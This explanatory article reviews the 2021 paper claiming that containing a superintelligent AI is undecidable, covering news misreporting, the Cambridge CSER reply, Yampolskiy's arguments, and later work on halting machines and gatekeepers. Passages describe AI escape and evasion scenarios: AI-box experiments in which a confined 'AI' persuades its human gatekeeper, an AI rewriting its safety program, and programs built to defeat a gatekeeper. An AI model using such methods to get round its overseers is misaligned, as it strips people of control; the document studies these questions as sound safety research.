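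A Spanish-language article at Israel Noticias quotes more of the paper than most English-language articles do, including passages on film recommendations, Asimov's laws and machines that maximise happiness. But it leaves out the proof and reports that a superintelligence, if one emerged, would be impossible to stop. It repeats ScienceAlert's claim, which is not in the paper, that one AI could hold all possible programs in its memory. It then replaces the danger of a safety program that may never halt with that of an AI deleting or rewriting the safety program. This is a real worry about powerful systems, but the theorem doesn't address it. The article also reverses the meaning of a quotation by describing the AI's objectives as potentially "comprensibles" (comprehensible) to humans. It places the authors in the United States, Australia and Madrid, perhaps because the paper acknowledges funding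 from the Australian government.

ScienceAlert republished the article several times. One undated version gave the date of the scientists' verdict as "January 2021" but still called the study recent. On 18 September 2022 the article returned under the headline "Researchers Say It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI". This version dated the verdict to 2021 but still referred to "the new paper". It also added "(and control)" to the statement that people needed a simulation they could analyse.

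Two days later the technology site Fudzilla published *Boffins warn that no one could control an AI supercomputer* (2022), which had the same two words in the same place. The article did not date the research, so readers would have taken a January 2021 paper, with a proof from 2016, for a new warning.

ScienceAlert's version of 14 June 2023 is headlined *Calculations Suggest It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI* (Nield, 2023). The verb in the headline changed from "Show" to "Say" to "Suggest" over the three dated versions, but all three kept "not containable" in the text. ScienceAlert removed Cebrian's remarks, added ChatGPT to the opening sentence, and added the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The letter's signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had asked earlier that year for a pause of at least six months in AI work.

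The letter does not fit the article well. Its signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once people are "confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks "manageable". The theorem rules out a method that is right about every program, which is a much higher standard. If control were impossible, as the headline suggests, six months of safety research could not achieve it. ScienceAlert explained that it had updated the article for the AI advances of 2023, but neither that version nor the 2022 one mentions the Cambridge reply or any other criticism of the paper's public claims.

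In June 2026 someone posted the 2023 version on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The post had only the one point every submission starts with and no comments.

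## Replies to the coverage and its use in arguments about AI risk

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply to the paper on 25 February 2021, about six weeks after the press release. Its writers, who are not named, thank Jose Orallo, Shahar Avin and Sonja Amadae for discussion and Sean O hEigeartaigh for editing. They describe the dangers of AI as potentially great and were not trying to play them down.

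Some people who replied to the coverage objected to popular summaries that made it seem impossible to design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. They wrote that if this were true, people would have to take resources away from formal verification and AI safety research, because both fields would be working on unsolvable problems.

### The Cambridge argument

According to the reply, the core of the paper is not original and goes back to Rice's theorem of 1953. The writers illustrate this with a two-step program that runs a second program and then calls an unsafe function. This is essentially HaltHarm, but with a small gap. The whole program would also be unsafe if the second program called the unsafe function itself and then looped forever. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this by stipulating that the Turing machine inside HaltHarm cannot affect the outside world.

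It is fair to credit Rice for the method. But his theorem covers only a program's outputs, and a program may harm someone while it is still running, so the paper needed its own short reduction from the halting problem.

The main objection is that engineers do not work with arbitrary programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and engineers reason successfully about far more complicated software every day. The critics compare this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. They also mention that researchers have proved that an operating system was implemented correctly. Such proofs are evidence about particular programs, not about a superintelligence.

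The writers knew that Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to preempt this objection with Assumption 2, under which a superintelligent machine can simulate any program. They reply that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, they argue, and a system that ran programs indiscriminately would hardly be superintelligent. A sensible machine would choose programs that are likely to finish and to help. The writers also use the paper's quotation from Turing against it. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people are not unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for the programs they choose to carry out.

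CSER's writers concede at the end of their reply that an AI's program may be so complex that people fail in practice to predict what it will do, even if nothing in computability theory prevents them. They call unintended consequences of this kind a great potential source of risk.

### Whether a universal machine is unpredictable

The reply's comparison with Pythagoras works for one program running on one input, but a superintelligence would receive a new input every time the world changed. HaltHarm is a single program, only two lines long, yet no algorithm can decide for every input whether it will do harm. Studying one program at a time does not remove the undecidability, because it can arise from the inputs alone.

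The ability to run any program isn't enough to make a machine's harmfulness undecidable. A rented cloud server runs whatever its customers submit, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether a customer's job will finish. But if the server has no connection to the locks on the building's doors, the operator can be sure that no job will unlock them. Even if the server is connected, the operator could install a short program that controls the locks and ignores the results of every job, and could verify that program separately.

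The difficulty arises when a harmful action depends on the outcome of an open-ended computation, as it does in HaltHarm. If a machine obeyed any instruction of the form "run this program, and release the poison when it stops", no algorithm could tell which instructions were deadly. A machine that abandoned any program still running after an hour would not have this problem. CSER's remedy is thus stronger than necessary. Designers could let an AI run arbitrary programs if they controlled what actions the results could trigger.

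This may be hard to arrange for a machine whose purpose is to act on what it computes. The reply covers arbitrary subroutines but not the open-ended input that Alfonseca and colleagues expect a superintelligence to have. Even if every subroutine were certain to finish, proving the machine harmless would still require a precise description of harm and the world.

### What the reply attributes to the paper

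CSER's writers say Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that "AI safety is impossible when it comes to superintelligent systems". This overstates the paper's conclusion, and the reply omits the paper's qualifications about total containment, error rates and practical safety.

The paper does invite the stronger reading in two places. Just before Corollary 3, it refers to "the impossibility of deciding whether a superintelligent machine R will harm humans", which sounds like a statement about one machine. It also calls formal verification unusable for superintelligence, which is close to the view that CSER set out to rebut. The complaint in CSER's reply that the paper does not explain its conclusions clearly is therefore reasonable. However, the reply's summary of the paper fits the Max Planck Society's announcement better than the paper itself. The reply never mentions the announcement, although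 many of the popular summaries were copies of it.

### Mind Matters and the case against superintelligence

Some commentators used the story to argue that there was nothing to worry about. The Walter Bradley Center's site, Mind Matters, quoted ScienceAlert and then Eric Holloway, who attributes recent progress in AI mostly to faster computers and more data and thinks the basic techniques have hardly changed since the 1970s. The site also suggested that the experts who warn of a robot apocalypse may "need it to" happen.

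A second article, Mind Matters' *Would Super AI Cure Cancer — or Destroy the Earth?*, quotes the Max Planck press release at length. According to its subheading, the institute's computer scientists think people "not only don't but can't know" which of the two a superintelligence would do. The article then argues that the question will never arise. It claims that many operations of the human mind, including ordinary common sense, are not computable, so no computer can perform them. It adds that AI is not creative, has no experiences and succeeds only at narrow tasks such as chess, where the rules describe everything there is to know.

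If common sense were not computable, as the article claims, no computer could be superintelligent. But the article gives no argument for this claim, and nobody has shown it to be true. The claim about narrow tasks is less plausible now that language models write programs, answer questions and operate software tools. None of these reasons comes from the paper. If superintelligence is impossible, Corollary 3 describes machines that will never exist, but Theorem 1 is still true of ordinary software.

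Mind Matters also raised its own doubts about safety measures before arguing that a superintelligence could not exist. It suggested that a superintelligence cut off from the internet might outwit its guards, and that one with good aims might not be "bound by mere human programming". But a program can do harm without breaking free of its programming; HaltHarm, for example, harms people by following its instructions exactly.

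### Yampolskiy's case that AI is uncontrollable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has long argued that advanced AI would be too dangerous because nobody could fully control it. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, collects evidence for this from several fields, including the containment result. He acknowledges that the proof covers only arbitrary programs, a limitation that CSER pointed out seven months later, but argues that the first artificial general intelligence will in practice be an arbitrary program.

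Yampolskiy's argument is the best answer to CSER in the literature that cites the paper, but it changes the meaning of "arbitrary". In the theorem, the word means that a checker must be right about every program. Yampolskiy means that the developers of the first such system will not have chosen its program for ease of checking. The theorem does not imply that the safety of one such program must stay unknown. His point is a practical one about how companies build AI. CSER's writers assume that engineers can write transparent code, but developers mostly train modern AI systems, which produces a vast set of numbers that nobody wrote and few people can interpret.

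Alfonseca and colleagues had in turn drawn on Yampolskiy's work. They quote his 2012 advice never to let an AI out of its box, and they cite his later work on verification for the limits of using one AI to verify another. The paper and his case for uncontrollability therefore share some of their support and are not two independent arguments, although the theorem does not depend on his work.

### Later research on undecidability

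Researchers who cite the paper have mostly accepted its theorem and disagreed about what to do next. Fox disputes its use of Rice's theorem but still expects containment to be undecidable, partly because of experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him, using only a chat interface. Yudkowsky succeeded in three of five attempts.

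These experiments are a good reason to worry about human gatekeepers, but they are poor evidence of undecidability. A gatekeeper can be persuaded to open the box even when its contents are easy to analyse.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) take the paper as a reason to build AI differently. Alignment here means that an AI system does what its designers intend. Melo and colleagues suppose that we have a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Even then, no verifier can determine, for every AI model, whether all its outputs will satisfy the judge. As in the halting problem, a programmer could write a model that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict.

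Melo and colleagues propose building systems from a few components proved to be safe, rather than starting from an arbitrary model. Combining these components only in ways that preserve safety yields an unlimited number of safe systems. This is a more detailed version of CSER's advice to design predictable programs.

Their main example is an ordinary neural network, which always stops because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ possible inputs, so the obstacle is the amount of work rather than the halting problem. Even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which allows about 10²³⁶ different inputs. Running the judge on each output as it appears and replacing any unacceptable output with a harmless one takes far less computation.

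This filter works only as well as its judge, and Melo and colleagues admit that writing the judge is the main difficulty. They also point out that the guarantee can fail when a program calls a language model repeatedly, as AI agents do. Each call may finish while the loop around it runs forever. And because the judge examines only single outputs, a hundred acceptable outputs could still add up to something harmful. The researchers suggest forcing the whole system into a final state after a limited number of steps, which would also limit what it could do.

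The title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), suggests more than this. As the preprint acknowledges, a system that always halts is not necessarily aligned. Guaranteed halting only makes it possible in principle to check whether the system is aligned.

### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies the 2021 paper's construction to AI assistants that write small programs and submit them for approval. A gatekeeper may read each program for as long as it needs, but must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. One rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. As in HaltHarm, a program can try to solve a puzzle and open the safe only once it succeeds, so it obeys the rule exactly when the puzzle has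 no solution.

Pérez-Acle adds a distinction that the news coverage lacked. A gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation by running the program in isolation until it opens the safe. But no method can confirm every program that will never open the safe, because a program that has behaved well for a million steps may still open it at the next one. If the rule is instead that a program must eventually answer every request, no method can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every compliant program.

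Pérez-Acle also shows that every gatekeeper that never approves a dangerous program must fail to approve some harmless program only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's code. This program searches for the gatekeeper's approval of the program and opens the safe if it finds it. The gatekeeper can't approve the program, because approval would make it dangerous. The search therefore never succeeds, the safe stays shut, and the program is harmless but unapproved. Pérez-Acle built such programs against four simple gatekeepers, and each needed fewer than a thousand characters beyond the gatekeeper's code.

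Every rule becomes decidable if it covers only a program's first T steps, but a checker that is always right about those steps must spend almost that long on at least one program. Checkers can be much faster if they can reject some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle notes that software already in use works this way. A checker can do its job if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, without having to classify all the others.

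CSER's writers had claimed that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that this obstacle to prediction was rare among them, but that it arose every time with programs written to defeat a gatekeeper. The result supports CSER's claim for random programs, but he warns that his sample does not represent the programs real AI agents write. A capable AI trying to get past its gatekeeper would not choose programs at random.
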